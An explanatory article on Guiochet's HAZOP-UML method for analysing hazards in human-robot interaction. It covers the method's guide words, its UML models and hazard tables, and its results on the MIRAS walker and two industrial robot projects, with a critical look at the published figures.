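# HAZOP-UML: Jérémie Guiochet's method for hazard analysis of human–robot interaction

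## What HAZOP-UML is for and where it came from

HAZOP-UML is a method for finding the hazards that arise when a person and a robot carry out a task together. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a fall that the robot causes. The analyst first describes the task in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard set of diagrams for systems and software. The analyst then combines each element of the diagrams with prompts called guide words, such as "no", "early" or "other than", to imagine how that part of the task could go wrong. The guide words come from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which the process industries have used for decades to look for problems in plant designs.

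Jérémie Guiochet and colleagues developed HAZOP-UML at LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse. The main paper on it is Guiochet's *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (*Safety Science*, vol. 84, 2016, pp. 225–237). By then the group had tried the method on three robots, in French and European projects whose partners included KUKA Robotics, Airbus Group and Robosoft.

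### Why existing techniques fitted robots badly

Guiochet was writing about robots that would soon enter homes, workplaces and hospitals, where they would work next to people and sometimes touch them. Testing alone cannot show that such a robot is safe, because it moves through unstructured places its designers have never seen, and nobody can guarantee that the tests cover every main scenario. Quantitative risk analysis doesn't work well either, because it needs probabilities, and credible ones are hard to find for the behaviour of an elderly patient or for software that makes its own decisions.

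The standards of the time gave manufacturers little help with this. Some manufacturers relied on the European machinery directive and ISO 13849-1, but these cover machines in general and do not fully apply when a person and a robot are in physical contact. IEC 61508, the generic standard for safety-related electronics, is hard to apply to a robot whose behaviour is uncertain, and it advises against using AI to correct faults above its lowest safety level. Among newer standards, ISO 10218-1 covered industrial robots that might share a workspace with people, and ISO 13482 followed in 2014 for personal care robots. Medical robots had no standard of their own and counted as "active medical devices". All of these documents recommended risk management and sensible design, but according to Guiochet, none gave specific guidance on risk analysis techniques. Researchers had also published many studies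 on estimating and reducing the risk of collisions, but few on how to analyse risk.

Guiochet set four objectives for a technique that would fill it:

1. Analysts can apply it from the very beginning of development.
2. It includes human activity as a source of hazard.
3. It guides analysts with a list of guide words.
4. It focuses on operational hazards, meaning those that come from the robot's tasks and its interaction with people.

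HAZOP-UML focuses on operational hazards. It excludes hazards of the machine itself, such as electrocution and explosion, because existing standards already cover them.

Guiochet wanted to start the analysis early, which also limited the choice of technique. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) examines how each part of a system could fail and how serious the failure would be. Both suit a design that is already well advanced. Of the most widely used techniques, that left preliminary hazard analysis, an early list of hazards that experts usually draw up in a workshop, and HAZOP, which already has the guide words Guiochet wanted.

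### HAZOP in a chemical plant

Engineers at the British company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s and 1970s, and it has had an international standard, IEC 61882, since 2001. A team divides the plant into sections, lists the relevant parameters for each section, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and combines each parameter with each guide word. Temperature with "more" gives "temperature too high", and flow with "reverse" gives "the product flows backwards". The team skips combinations that mean nothing, such as "reverse temperature". Each remaining combination describes a deviation from what the designers intended. The team asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and what protection the plant has or needs, and records the answers in a table.

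A HAZOP team starts from a process that isn't doing what it should, whether or not anything has broken, while an FMECA analyst starts from a broken component. This is an advantage for a robot that works with people, because a hazard can arise without a component failing, as when a patient lets go of a handle at the wrong moment.

Guiochet credits HAZOP's success to its simplicity and to how early a team can use it, but he also lists its weaknesses. The analysis depends on the choice of parameters, and an analyst who leaves one out will never examine its deviations. There is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, so the adaptation relies on the expertise of whoever tries it first. Too many guide words or too much detail produces an unmanageable number of combinations, while too few guide words make the analysis incomplete. The work also takes a lot of staff time, with about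 40 team meetings possible for a medium-sized chemical plant. The result depends heavily on the analyst's ability and on how well the team works together.

### What the UML diagrams show

UML 2 has thirteen types of diagram. Some describe structure, such as the classes in a piece of software, and others describe behaviour over time. HAZOP-UML uses three of the behavioural ones, which are easiest to explain through MIRAS, the running example in Guiochet's paper. MIRAS is a robotic walker with a mobile base and a moving handlebar. A French project developed it between 2009 and 2013 for people in elderly care centres whose problems with gait and orientation are too severe for an ordinary wheeled walker. It helps them stand up, walk and sit down, monitors their health, and can raise an alarm.

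A use case is one service that the system provides. The use case diagram for MIRAS shows the robot as a box, with its services (standing up, strolling, sitting down, handling alarms) inside and the patient and medical staff outside. A short text accompanies each use case and states what must be true before it starts, when it ends, and throughout. Before the standing-up operation, for example, the patient must be sitting down, the robot must be in front of the patient, and the battery must have enough charge for this task and for helping the patient sit down again. The patient must hold both handles throughout the operation.

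A sequence diagram shows one scenario of a use case, with time running from top to bottom. The patient and the robot each have a vertical line, and arrows between the lines stand for messages. A message can be data, a gesture, a spoken word, a command through a control panel, or direct physical contact. In the normal scenario for standing up, the patient takes hold of the handles and the robot detects this. The patient then begins to rise by putting force on the handles, and the robot switches to its standing-up mode and assists the movement. At the end it changes to strolling mode. A scenario in which the patient lets go halfway needs its own diagram. Guiochet reports that doctors and mechanical engineers with no training in UML could follow these diagrams, which matters because they know whether the diagrams are right.

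A state machine shows the robot's operating modes and the transitions between them. For MIRAS, the modes include idle, standing up, strolling, sitting down, balance management and alarm. Each transition can have an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold for it to happen, and an action the robot performs during it. For example, a physiological problem in the patient triggers the transition to alarm mode, and the action is to send the alarm.

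### Diagram elements in place of process parameters

In a chemical plant the parameters are easy to name, because engineers already describe the process in terms of temperature, pressure and flow. A robot helping someone out of a chair has no such obvious parameters, so Guiochet's central idea is to use elements of the UML diagrams instead. The analyst applies the guide words to the conditions of the use cases, the messages in the sequence diagrams and the parts of the state machine. For example, combining "no" with the condition that the robot is in front of the patient gives a case where the patient tries to stand up while the robot is in the wrong place. The patient could overexert themselves and then fall.

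This partly addresses the weaknesses of HAZOP. The diagrams supply a finite list of parameters, so the analyst no longer has to invent one. Guiochet also used the formal definition of UML to work out in advance what each guide word means for each kind of element. Human activity needs no special treatment, because the patient sends messages just as the robot does, and those messages can be late, missing or wrong in the same ways.

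The method still depends on the analyst. Two people may interpret the same guide word differently, which Guiochet accepts because the aim is to find the hazard, no matter which word led to it. That is a fair answer as long as some word does lead to it. He does not claim that one always will, and writes that no single technique can find all hazards. The method also depends on the diagrams, since an analyst cannot apply a guide word to a step that is missing from them.

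### From an ultrasound robot to HAZOP-UML

The method grew out of work on a medical robot called TER. A doctor at a hospital moved a dummy ultrasound probe, and a remote robot driven by pneumatic artificial muscles repeated the movement with a real probe on the patient's body. In *Safety Analysis of a Medical Robot for Tele-echography* (2002), Guiochet and Vilchis chose UML because engineers found formal specification languages unfamiliar and hard to apply, and because the developers had to understand medical specialists' requirements and explain the system back to them. They treated a human error as a normal scenario with one wrong message in it. For example, the operator might pressurise the muscles before positioning the patient or forget to connect to the doctor's site, or the patient might try to grab the robot. They used FMECA and fault trees for the analysis itself. They admitted that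 UML gave them no guidelines for tracing how a failure would spread, and that the number of diagrams could grow quickly.

Two years later Guiochet, Motet and colleagues, in *Toward a Human-Centered UML for Risk Analysis*, made this more systematic. They broke the UML message into its elements (sender, receiver, timing, order, arguments and so on) and derived eleven ways in which a message could go wrong. In one example, the operator sends a message to set the air pressure in the muscles. If the operator omits it, the robot doesn't move and the patient waits, which they rated as minor. If the operator sets the pressure too high, the robot may make uncontrolled and harmful movements, which they rated as catastrophic. They recorded the errors in an FMECA table and did not use HAZOP, but several of the eleven match HAZOP guide words. Omission corresponds to "no", "too soon or too late" to "early"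 and "late", and a wrong value to "more" or "less".

The TER diagrams drew the system boundary around the robot's control system and showed its mechanical body as an outside participant. In 2016 Guiochet advised against this, because the analyst has to study the complete robot.

Other researchers were meanwhile applying HAZOP to UML for other purposes. Górski and Jarzębowicz in Poland developed a similarly named method, UML-HAZOP, which uses guide words to find defects in the diagrams themselves, such as editorial mistakes or a wrong understanding of what the diagram describes. Hansen, Wells and Maier applied HAZOP to UML descriptions of software architecture in 2004. Lano and colleagues reinterpreted the guide words for several types of UML diagram. Hawkins, Toyn and Bate objected to this approach in *An Approach to Designing Safety Critical Systems using the Unified Modelling Language*,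 and their objection applies to any HAZOP analysis of UML models. They argued that an effective analysis would have to cover every class, attribute, transition and interaction, which could take far too long even for a fairly small system. They proposed starting from a known hazard, tracing it back with a fault tree, and applying only three guide words (omission, commission and value) to the relevant transitions.

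That saves effort, but it assumes that somebody has already found the hazard, which is what HAZOP-UML is meant to do. Guiochet reduced the work differently. He kept a fuller set of guide words and restricted the diagrams to a high-level view of the robot in use, without its internal software objects. He lists Górski and Jarzębowicz, Hansen and colleagues, and several groups that worked on behavioural diagrams among his predecessors. He criticises them for either using very few guide words or not fully exploring the link with the elements of UML, and adds that none of them paid particular attention to human error.

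The Toulouse work began using HAZOP in 2010. The list in LAAS-CNRS's *Publications* (2025) begins in April of that year with *A UML-based method for risk analysis of human-robot interactions*, by Martin-Guillerez, Guiochet, Powell and Zanon. They adapted the guide words to use cases and sequence diagrams and tried them on a mobile robot with an arm and on a robotic walking assistant. The analysis gave "conclusive evidence that the modeled systems were not safe", which is useful to know about a design but doesn't show how many hazards the analysis missed. In June, *Experience with a Model-based Safety Analysis Process for Autonomous Service Robot*, by Martin-Guillerez, Guiochet and Powell, combined the adapted HAZOP with a preliminary hazard analysis and fault trees. In November, the same three researchers fitted it into the standard risk assessment process in *Experience with Model-Based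 User-Centered Risk Assessment for Service Robots*. They first analysed the hazards of the application without a robot, much as Guiochet and Vilchis had begun by modelling an ordinary ultrasound examination.

The name HAZOP-UML was in use by March 2011, when Do Hoang, Guiochet, Kaâniche and Powell presented *Model-Based Risk Analysis Of Human-Robot Interactions And Safety Argument Construction*. They added a step after the analysis, using its results as input to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They presented the combination again in February 2012, in *Human-robot interactions*. By June 2013, when *Model-Based Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interactions* appeared, the walking robot was in clinical validation. Guiochet's 2016 paper brought together the guide words for use cases, messages and state machines and the results of all three robot projects.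 It was the first time anyone in the group had set out the whole method in one place.

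## Carrying out an analysis: models, guide words and the hazard table

The analyst first draws the diagrams and asks people who know the robot and its setting to check them. For MIRAS, robotics researchers and hospital doctors checked them. The analyst then applies guide words to one element at a time, enters the results in a table, and finally draws up three lists from the table. The example here is the standing-up operation of MIRAS, numbered UC02 in the project's documents.

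### Drawing the diagrams

UML has many more features than HAZOP-UML needs, and some of them hinder the analysis. Guiochet gives several rules for keeping the diagrams simple. *Analyse et justification de la sécurité de systèmes robotiques en interaction physique avec l'humain* (Do Hoang, 2015), a doctoral thesis that Guiochet co-supervised, gives further reasons for some of these rules.

- Treat the whole robot as the system, including its mechanical parts. Some analysts draw the boundary around the controller only, but for some components it is hard to say where the mechanics end and the electronics begin.
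- Keep to one level of detail in each diagram. Mixing high-level requirements with implementation constraints leads to errors. A high-level view also keeps the number of deviations under control, which *Experience with Model-Based User-Centered Risk Assessment for Service Robots* lists among the main benefits of the approach.
- Leave out "include" and "extend" relations between use cases. In UML, "include" means that one use case always contains another, and "extend" means that one can add steps to another. Guiochet warns that people often misunderstand these relations, and that they make it unclear how to apply the method.
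- Leave out fragments, which are boxes that mark part of a sequence diagram as a loop or a choice. Draw a separate diagram for each alternative instead. Each diagram then has a single order of messages, which the analyst needs when looking for messages out of order.
- Draw only the people and the robot in a sequence diagram, and leave out the software objects inside the robot. Early in a project, nobody may have designed those objects yet. Even the form of a message can stay open. Do Hoang's example is a message telling the robot to pause, which the designers could later turn into a push button or a gesture.

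For state machines, Do Hoang also leaves out concurrent states, decision points and junctions. Plain states and transitions can express the same things, and simple diagrams are easier to discuss with safety experts. For example, a choice between two outcomes becomes two transitions from the same state with different conditions.

The analyst also writes out the conditions of each use case in a short table, divided into preconditions, postconditions and invariants, which must hold throughout. Guiochet added invariants to UML's description of a use case so that safety requirements, such as a maximum speed of 20 cm/s, would go through the analysis too. Do Hoang reports that experts offered such requirements as soon as modelling began. The standing-up operation has nine conditions:

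- Before it starts, the patient is sitting down, the robot is waiting for the standing-up operation, the battery charge is sufficient for this task and for helping the patient to sit down, and the robot is in front of the patient.
- At the end, the patient is standing up and the robot is in admittance mode, in which it moves in response to the forces that the patient applies.
- Throughout, the patient holds both handles, the robot is in standing-up mode, and the patient's physiological readings are acceptable.

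### Applying the guide words

The procedure has three nested loops. The analyst picks an entity, which is a use case, a message or a state machine, then goes through its attributes and combines each one with each guide word. Each combination that makes sense gives a deviation, which the analyst examines as in an ordinary HAZOP.

The table gives a selection of Guiochet's general meanings for the combinations, which analysts can add to or change.

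| Attribute | Guide word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case condition | No | Nothing checks the condition, so it could be true or false |
| Use-case condition | Other than | The robot treats the condition as true when it is false, or the reverse |
| Use-case condition | Part of | The check covers only part of the condition |
| Use-case condition | Late | The check comes too late to match what is happening around the robot |
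| Message ordering | Before | The message comes before another that should precede it |
| Message timing | Early | The message comes sooner than intended by the clock |
| Message lifelines | Other than | The message goes to the wrong receiver |
| Message argument | More | The message carries too high a value |
| Transition destination | Other than | The robot switches to the wrong mode |
| Transition event | No | The robot switches mode although the triggering event has not occurred |
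| Transition action | Late | The robot switches mode but performs the action too late |

Use-case conditions have six guide words: the four in the table, "early", and "as well as". "As well as" covers a check that is correct but misses another, unexpected condition that also holds. The HAZOP standard lists eleven guide words, but Guiochet gave only these six a meaning for conditions and removed interpretations that repeated one another. With nine conditions and six guide words, the standing-up operation has about 54 possible deviations. The count is approximate because some combinations mean nothing and others suggest more than one deviation.

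One of the 54 is the earlier example, which combines "the robot is in front of the patient" with "no". Nothing has checked the robot's position, so the patient may try to stand up without support in the right place and fall. Guiochet describes this fall as catastrophic in this case study.

A message has five attributes:

- Ordering is the message's place among the other messages. Guiochet treats each sequence diagram as one valid order of events. The diagram doesn't forbid other orders, but some of them may be hazardous. The nine guide words for ordering cover messages that are missing, unexpected, repeated or in the wrong order.
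- Timing concerns the clock. A message can come in the right order and still be too early or too late, and it can also come both at the right time and at a wrong one.
- Lifelines are the sender and the receiver. Their six guide words matter most when several people or robots take part, because a message can then reach the wrong one or too many of them.
- The guard condition must hold for the message to go ahead. In the standing-up diagram, the robot changes to strolling mode only once the rising movement has ended. The guide words are the same as for use-case conditions, except that "early" is absent.
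- Arguments are the values that a message carries. The force that the patient applies to the handles, for example, could be missing, too high or too low.

A message with all five attributes has 29 combinations. Most messages in the standing-up diagram have fewer, because only one has an argument and only one has a guard condition.

For each transition in a state machine, the analyst examines the transition itself and its destination, triggering event, condition and action. Many of the guide words' meanings specify whether the robot changes mode, because either outcome can be dangerous. If "other than" applies to the event, for example, the robot may fail to respond to the right event or may respond to a wrong one. In MIRAS, "late" applied to the alarm transition's action means that the robot detects a physiological problem and enters alarm mode, but sends the alarm to the staff too late.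 Some combinations don't work. Do Hoang could find no meaning for "part of" applied to an event and dropped that combination.

### Filling in the table

Each deviation gets a row in the table, which has twelve columns. Five columns identify the deviation: entity, line number, attribute, guide word and the deviation itself. Three describe its consequences: the effect on the use case (what happens to the robot's service), the effect in the real world (what happens to people) and the severity of the worst case. The remaining four hold possible causes, safety recommendations, remarks and hazard numbers.

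Guiochet's paper includes two rows from the MIRAS table for the standing-up operation, both about the condition that the battery charge is sufficient. They appear side by side here, with the original columns as rows.

| Column | "No" (line UC02.15) | "Other than" (line UC02.16) |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The charge is too low, but the robot starts the standing-up operation | The charge is high enough, but the robot treats it as too low |
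| Effect on the use case | The robot interrupts its movement while the patient is standing up or walking | The robot refuses to start |
| Effect in the real world | The patient loses balance or falls | The patient is confused |
| Severity | Severe, according to the hazard list | None |
| Possible causes | Hardware or software failure, or an error in the specification | Hardware or software failure, or an error in the specification |
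| Recommendation | Work out the worst-case power consumption beforehand, and use the lower bound of the estimated charge | None |
| Remarks | If the robot stops during the rise, the patient will most probably fall back onto the seat | None |
| Hazard | HN6, a fall due to imbalance caused by the robot | None |

The two rows have the same possible causes, but only one of the deviations can hurt anybody. An error that makes the robot too cautious leaves the patient safely seated, while the opposite error can leave the patient halfway up without support. The guide words also overlap, because "other than" strictly includes a robot that treats a low battery as full, which is nearly the same as the deviation under "no". The published "other than" row covers only the harmless error.

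The guide word "other than" can identify a more serious hazard than "no" when both are applied to the same condition. Do Hoang analysed how a patient would stand up from the second version of MIRAS, which had its own seat. One precondition was that the patient is sitting on the seat. With "no", the patient isn't there but the robot starts the standing-up movement anyway, which she rated as harmless. With "other than", the patient is there but the robot fails to detect them. The robot is then in the wrong mode, and its base could move and make the patient fall, which she rated as serious. With "part of", the patient is sitting badly and may be too light for the robot to detect properly. For that case she recommended a latch to hold the seat horizontal.

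Do Hoang's version of the table adds a column for the reliability required of a function, given as a safety integrity level from IEC 61508. For both serious deviations, she asked for level 2 in the function that detects the patient's position. The column for new safety requirements covered deviations that reliable functions alone could not prevent.

Message deviations go into the same table. The following example is invented, not taken from the MIRAS tables. The analyst applies the guide word "early" to the timing of the patient's push on the handles. The patient pushes before placing both feet firmly on the floor. The effect on the use case is that the robot detects the force and starts helping the patient up too soon. The real-world effect is that the patient comes up off balance and could fall. Possible causes are haste, confusion, or a robot that gives no clear sign of when it is ready.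 The analyst might recommend that the robot wait for a steady push before it moves. The hazard number is harder to fill in because the hazard involves both the patient's mistake and the robot's lifting.

### Three lists and the links between them

When the tables are complete, the analyst draws up separate lists of hazards, safety recommendations and hypotheses. The hypotheses are assumptions the analyst made to continue working, and experts in the field have to confirm them before the study is valid. For example, a doctor could confirm or reject the assumption that a patient will probably fall back onto the seat. Without a separate list, experts might never notice these assumptions in the tables.

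Numbered references link the lists to the tables. UC02.15 means line 15 of the table for use case 2, and UC12.SD01.19 means line 19 of the table for the first sequence diagram of use case 12. The MIRAS recommendation list gives the hazard number HN6 and the reference UC02.15 beside Rec2, which calls for the worst-case power calculation and a display of the remaining battery time. An engineer who wonders why the robot needs the display can follow the reference to the row about a robot that stops during the rise. The links also help when the design changes. *Document des cas d'utilisation* (Larré, Cabrera Castillos and Guiochet, 2017), a specification for a software tool, gave every condition, message and transition its own reference, so that deleting a message would also delete its rows in the table.

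These references need checking. In Guiochet's paper, the extract from the hazard list traces HN6 to lines 19 and 30 of a sequence diagram for standing up from the robot's seat, and doesn't mention UC02.15. The recommendation list by Do Hoang links those two lines to HN12 (loss of balance without a fall) and HN13 (fatigue). This may not be an error, because a line can involve several hazards, but a reader who started from HN6 in the published extract would not reach the battery problem.

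### Why the table usually omits likelihood

A risk assessment normally combines how bad an outcome is with how likely it is. The HAZOP-UML procedure has a step for this, but Guiochet leaves it to each project because he finds the information usually too complex or impossible to obtain. For the battery row, an analyst would need to know how often the robot's estimate of its charge will be wrong, and how often that will happen while a patient is halfway out of a chair. At the start of a project there may be no robot to observe. Do Hoang estimated the risks qualitatively for the version of MIRAS intended for clinical trials, but could not for the final version. If a project needs the probability of a combination of failures, she advises moving on to a technique such as fault trees.

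Without an estimate of likelihood, the analyst can judge a deviation only by the severity of its worst case, which can be worse than the usual outcome. In the battery row, the most probable outcome is that the patient ends up back on the seat. The severity column doesn't show this, so it is a poor guide to which severe hazards to deal with first.

### Deciding what counts as a hazard

The hardest part of the work comes after applying the guide words, when the analyst has to decide which table entries to list as hazards. The standard definition of a hazard, a potential source of harm, can fit both a cause and its consequence. As Guiochet points out, three columns of the table can therefore each contain a hazard: the deviation, the effect on the use case and the effect in the real world. In the battery row, the robot starts with too little charge, then stops, and then the patient falls. Each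 of these could reasonably go on the hazard list. An effect in the real world in one row was also often an effect on the use case in another.

Guiochet solved this by counting only the effect in the real world, which shortens the list. He made an exception where two hazards with the same effect would clearly need different treatment. HN2 and HN6 both end with the patient on the floor, but the robot causes only HN6. Do Hoang describes HN2 as a fall that could happen with an ordinary walker, for example because of misuse or a physiological problem. Engineers can reduce HN6 by making the robot's movements more reliable, but that would not help a patient who faints. Do Hoang also kept HN4, a fall with a late alarm or no alarm, as a separate hazard because the fault lies in the alarm system whatever caused the fall.

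Some entries don't fit the rule as easily. HN3 is a shutdown of the robot during use, which happens to the service and not to the patient. It closely resembles the effect on the use case in the battery row, yet that row refers only to HN6. The invented example of the early push is also hard to classify. It counts as misuse, which suggests HN2, but the robot lifted a patient who was not ready, which suggests HN6. HN6 is probably the more useful choice, since the remedy is to change how the robot responds to the push.

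Guiochet regards the difficulty of choosing the right level of description for a hazard as the main limit of the method. The diagrams and tables are easy to produce, but this choice takes a highly experienced analyst. It also affects the length of the hazard list. The MIRAS list has four separate entries for falls, and an analyst who merged them would report fewer hazards from the same tables without having missed any.

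## Judging an analysis: effort, tool support and hazards found in three projects

Guiochet tried HAZOP-UML in three research projects and published figures on the work each analysis took and the hazards it found. PHRIENDS (2006–2009) concerned a robot arm on a mobile base, both from KUKA, that worked beside people in a factory. The arm could take an object from a worker's hand or give one to the worker, who could stop the arm by touching it. MIRAS (2009–2013) produced the robotic walker. SAPHARI (2011–2015) concerned another mobile factory arm that carried boxes of parts between shelves and workstations through areas open to workers. When it got into difficulty, a worker could guide it by hand.

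### One analyst per project

Guiochet used the same procedure in all three projects. His laboratory recruited an analyst for each one and trained that person in the method. The analyst was an engineer for PHRIENDS, a postdoctoral researcher for MIRAS and a PhD student for SAPHARI. The analyst drew the diagrams, had experts check them, and then worked alone to apply the guide words. A colleague in the same laboratory who already knew the method revised the tables. Finally, experts in robotics and in the field of use discussed and approved the lists of hazards and recommendations.

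Guiochet argues that one person can do most of the work of a HAZOP team, because the experts have already put their knowledge into the diagrams and can confirm any assumptions afterwards. This saves a lot of meetings, but it relies on one person to think of the hazards. Experts who review the finished list are more likely to reject a hazard that makes no sense than to notice one that is missing.

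The MIRAS team followed the procedure less neatly. Do Hoang describes two successive analyses, the first of which took place before her thesis began and covered only some of the robot's functions. The risk analyses led to a recommendation that the second version of the walker have a seat, where a tired patient could rest or wait if the robot failed. The team then analysed the new version and found that the seat created new hazards, such as the patient falling off it.

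### How much work the analyses took

The table shows Guiochet's counts for use cases and sequence diagrams, with percentages added. An analysed deviation is one the analyst considered, and an interpreted deviation is one the analyst could give a meaning to.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Conditions | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Condition deviations analysed | 297 | 317 | 324 |
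| Condition deviations interpreted | 179 (60%) | 134 (42%) | 65 (20%) |
| Interpreted, with a recommendation | 120 | 72 | 50 |
| Sequence diagrams | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Message deviations analysed | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Message deviations interpreted | 589 (42%) | 163 (24%) | 87 (4%) |
| Interpreted, with a recommendation | 274 | 85 | 36 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a person-month, and the analysts revised their tables two or three times. Guiochet doesn't say whether this includes drawing the diagrams or the time that reviewers and experts spent. Half a person-month is about 80 working hours, which for SAPHARI is less than two minutes for each of the 2,520 deviations. This is plausible only if the analyst dismissed most of them at a glance, which is consistent with only 152 receiving an interpretation.

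Guiochet concludes that no combinatorial explosion occurred, which is right in the sense that the work grows in proportion to the size of the diagrams. The analyst never combines deviations, so twice as many messages means about twice as many deviations. The totals for MIRAS and SAPHARI come to exactly 13 and 18 deviations per message, which suggests that they were calculated by multiplication. Large models could still take a lot of work. At the SAPHARI rate, a model with 1,000 messages would give 18,000 deviations, and none of the three projects came close to that size. Because the analyst treats each deviation separately, a hazard that needs two things to go wrong at once also has no row of its own in the analysis table.

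The number of rows an analyst will have to fill in is much harder to predict. The PHRIENDS analyst interpreted 42% of the message deviations and the SAPHARI analyst only 4%. Both projects had a mobile arm working near people in a factory, so the type of robot probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference. The SAPHARI analyst may have been stricter, skipped deviations that repeated earlier ones, or drawn the diagrams in a different style. Each project had only one analyst, so the results can't show which explanation is right. Giving two analysts the same diagrams would help, but Guiochet reports no such test.

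SAPHARI had more hazards than PHRIENDS despite having fewer interpreted deviations (28 hazards from 152 deviations, compared with 21 from 768). The PHRIENDS analyst may have recorded the same hazards repeatedly, and the SAPHARI analyst may have divided hazards more finely, so the three totals are a poor measure of how thorough each analysis was.

Some of the published figures conflict. Guiochet writes that the three models were of nearly equal complexity, with 91 to 122 messages each, but his table lists only 52 for MIRAS. The table also lists 11 use cases for MIRAS, while the hazard list refers to use cases 12 and 13. According to Do Hoang, use cases 1 to 11 describe the first version of the walker and the later ones came with the second, so the MIRAS counts may leave out part of the work.

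### Which guide words proved useful

Guiochet published the number of interpretations for each guide word in PHRIENDS. For the conditions of use cases, "no" and "other than" accounted for 134 of the 179 interpretations. The analyst found a meaning for all 95 deviations under "other than", but for only 3 of the 39 under "late". For messages, more than half of the interpretations concerned arguments, such as a value that was missing or too high. Another 75 concerned messages that were never sent.

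The message counts add up to 1,377 analysed and 570 interpreted deviations, but the main table gives 1,397 and 589. The cause is probably a misprint in the entry for "as well as" applied to arguments, which gives 71 and 2. If these were 91 and 21, both totals would match the main table.

The analyst left several guide words unused:

- All six for lifelines, because the diagrams had only one robot and one person.
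- All five for guard conditions, because no message had a guard condition.
- "Less than" for ordering, because the diagrams didn't specify how often any message should be sent.
- "Part of" for ordering, because the diagrams were too high-level to divide a message into parts.

Guiochet kept these guide words because other systems may need them. The PHRIENDS analysis left them out only because of how its diagrams were drawn, and that was a modelling choice. A factory usually has more than one worker. If one worker signals to the robot while another is standing in its path, a model with a single person won't reveal the problem.

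For the MIRAS state machine, Do Hoang found a use for every guide word in her table except "early" applied to a transition's condition.

### Comparison with a preliminary hazard analysis

The MIRAS team also carried out a preliminary hazard analysis (PHA), which Guiochet could compare with HAZOP-UML. Do Hoang describes the PHA as several brainstorming meetings with staff from ISIR, the robotics laboratory that was developing the robot's functions. The table shows how many times each hazard came up in the PHA and in the three parts of HAZOP-UML.

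| Hazard | PHA | Use cases | Sequence diagrams | State machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HN1: incorrect posture of the patient | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| HN2: fall not caused by the robot | 0 | 29 | 27 | 30 |
| HN3: robot shuts down during use | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| HN4: fall with a late alarm or none | 0 | 11 | 13 | 32 |
| HN5: physiological problem with a late alarm or none | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| HN6: fall caused by the robot | 10 | 51 | 37 | 10 |
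| HN7: robot keeps moving after detecting a problem | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| HN8: robot traps the patient or clothing | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| HN9: collision with the patient | 2 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| HN10: collision with another person | 0 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| HN11: disturbance of medical staff | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HN12: loss of balance caused by the robot, without a fall | 11 | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| HN13: fatigue from handling the robot | 12 | 1 | 53 | 21 |
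| HN14: injury from sudden movement while on the seat | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| HN15: fall from the robot's seat | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| HN16: frequent false alarms | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The PHA found 8 of the 16 hazards, and HAZOP-UML found all 16. Guiochet's preprint omits the PHA figures for HN1 and HN3, which would lower the PHA's count to 6, but the journal version and Do Hoang's thesis both include them. Do Hoang lists 15 hazards because she excluded HN14 as part of a wheelchair mode outside the project's scope. In her text she names only HN2 and HN10 as hazards the PHA missed, although her table shows seven.

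The PHA hazards all concern the patient using the robot, who might fall, tire or get trapped. Of the eight extra hazards, four involve alarms or the robot's response to a problem (HN4, HN5, HN7 and HN16), and two involve other people (HN10 and HN11). These are easy to overlook when thinking about what a walker might do to its user, but they come up when an analyst works through every service the robot provides. Guiochet gives the example of HN11, disturbance of medical staff, which matters when they need to reach a patient in an emergency.

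HN11 came up only once in the analysis, while HN6 came up 98 times. Repetition gives some protection against mistakes, because an analyst could overlook dozens of deviations and still find HN6, whereas hastily dismissing one deviation would have removed HN11 from the list.

Use cases and sequence diagrams complemented each other. The analysis identified 14 hazards from the use cases and 13 from the sequence diagrams. Three came only from the use cases (HN3, HN7 and HN11) and two only from the sequence diagrams (HN14 and HN16).

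The state machine added no new hazards, but it gave more ways of reaching known ones, including 32 ways of reaching a fall with a late alarm or no alarm. Do Hoang considered 385 deviations of the state machine, interpreted 215 ("analysed" in Guiochet's table) and made recommendations for 161. She reports that many of these deviations were new to the team and led to new recommendations. On this evidence, the state machine is worth including to find causes and remedies, though an analyst could leave it out if they only want a list of hazards.

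Guiochet doesn't say whether the analyst knew the PHA results, but Do Hoang writes that the PHA came first and inevitably influenced HAZOP-UML. She admits that the result may look biased, and replies that guide words led directly to every hazard the two methods shared. This doesn't rule out bias, because it is easier to connect a guide word to a hazard one already has in mind. Complete overlap between independent analyses would have suggested that few hazards remained to be found, but these analyses weren't independent, so their overlap is only weak evidence of that.

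The eight extra hazards are better evidence, since they can't have come from the PHA. But Guiochet doesn't say how long the PHA meetings lasted, and any group might find more hazards with another two weeks of work. A workshop that included nurses might have thought of HN11. The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides hazards such as falls. Above all, the comparison covers one robot, and there was no independent list of its true hazards. It shows that HAZOP-UML can find hazards a workshop missed, but not how many both missed.

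### Limits that Guiochet admits

Guiochet writes that nobody can formally prove the list of guide words complete, and that he relies on the three projects to judge it. He still considers the list sufficient to find all the major hazards. The projects don't support such a strong claim, because in each of them the only people who could notice a missing hazard had helped with the analysis.

HAZOP-UML covers only operational hazards, so a project needs other techniques for hazards of the machine itself. The diagrams and tables also have no explicit place for the surroundings. The same scenario could go wrong in different ways, or with worse consequences, depending on whether the light is bright or nearly absent. An analyst could write "the room is well lit" as an invariant of a use case and apply the guide words to it, but nothing in the method prompts this. Guiochet calls this an open issue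 and suggests adding such conditions to the UML models.

The last limit is that formulating hazards takes experience. Engineers from electronics, computer science and risk management learned the method in a few days, which Guiochet counts as a major advantage. But the newly trained analysts in the three projects also had experienced colleagues to revise their work, so a company that only trained its own engineer for a few days might not get the same results.

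### From spreadsheets to an unsupported tool

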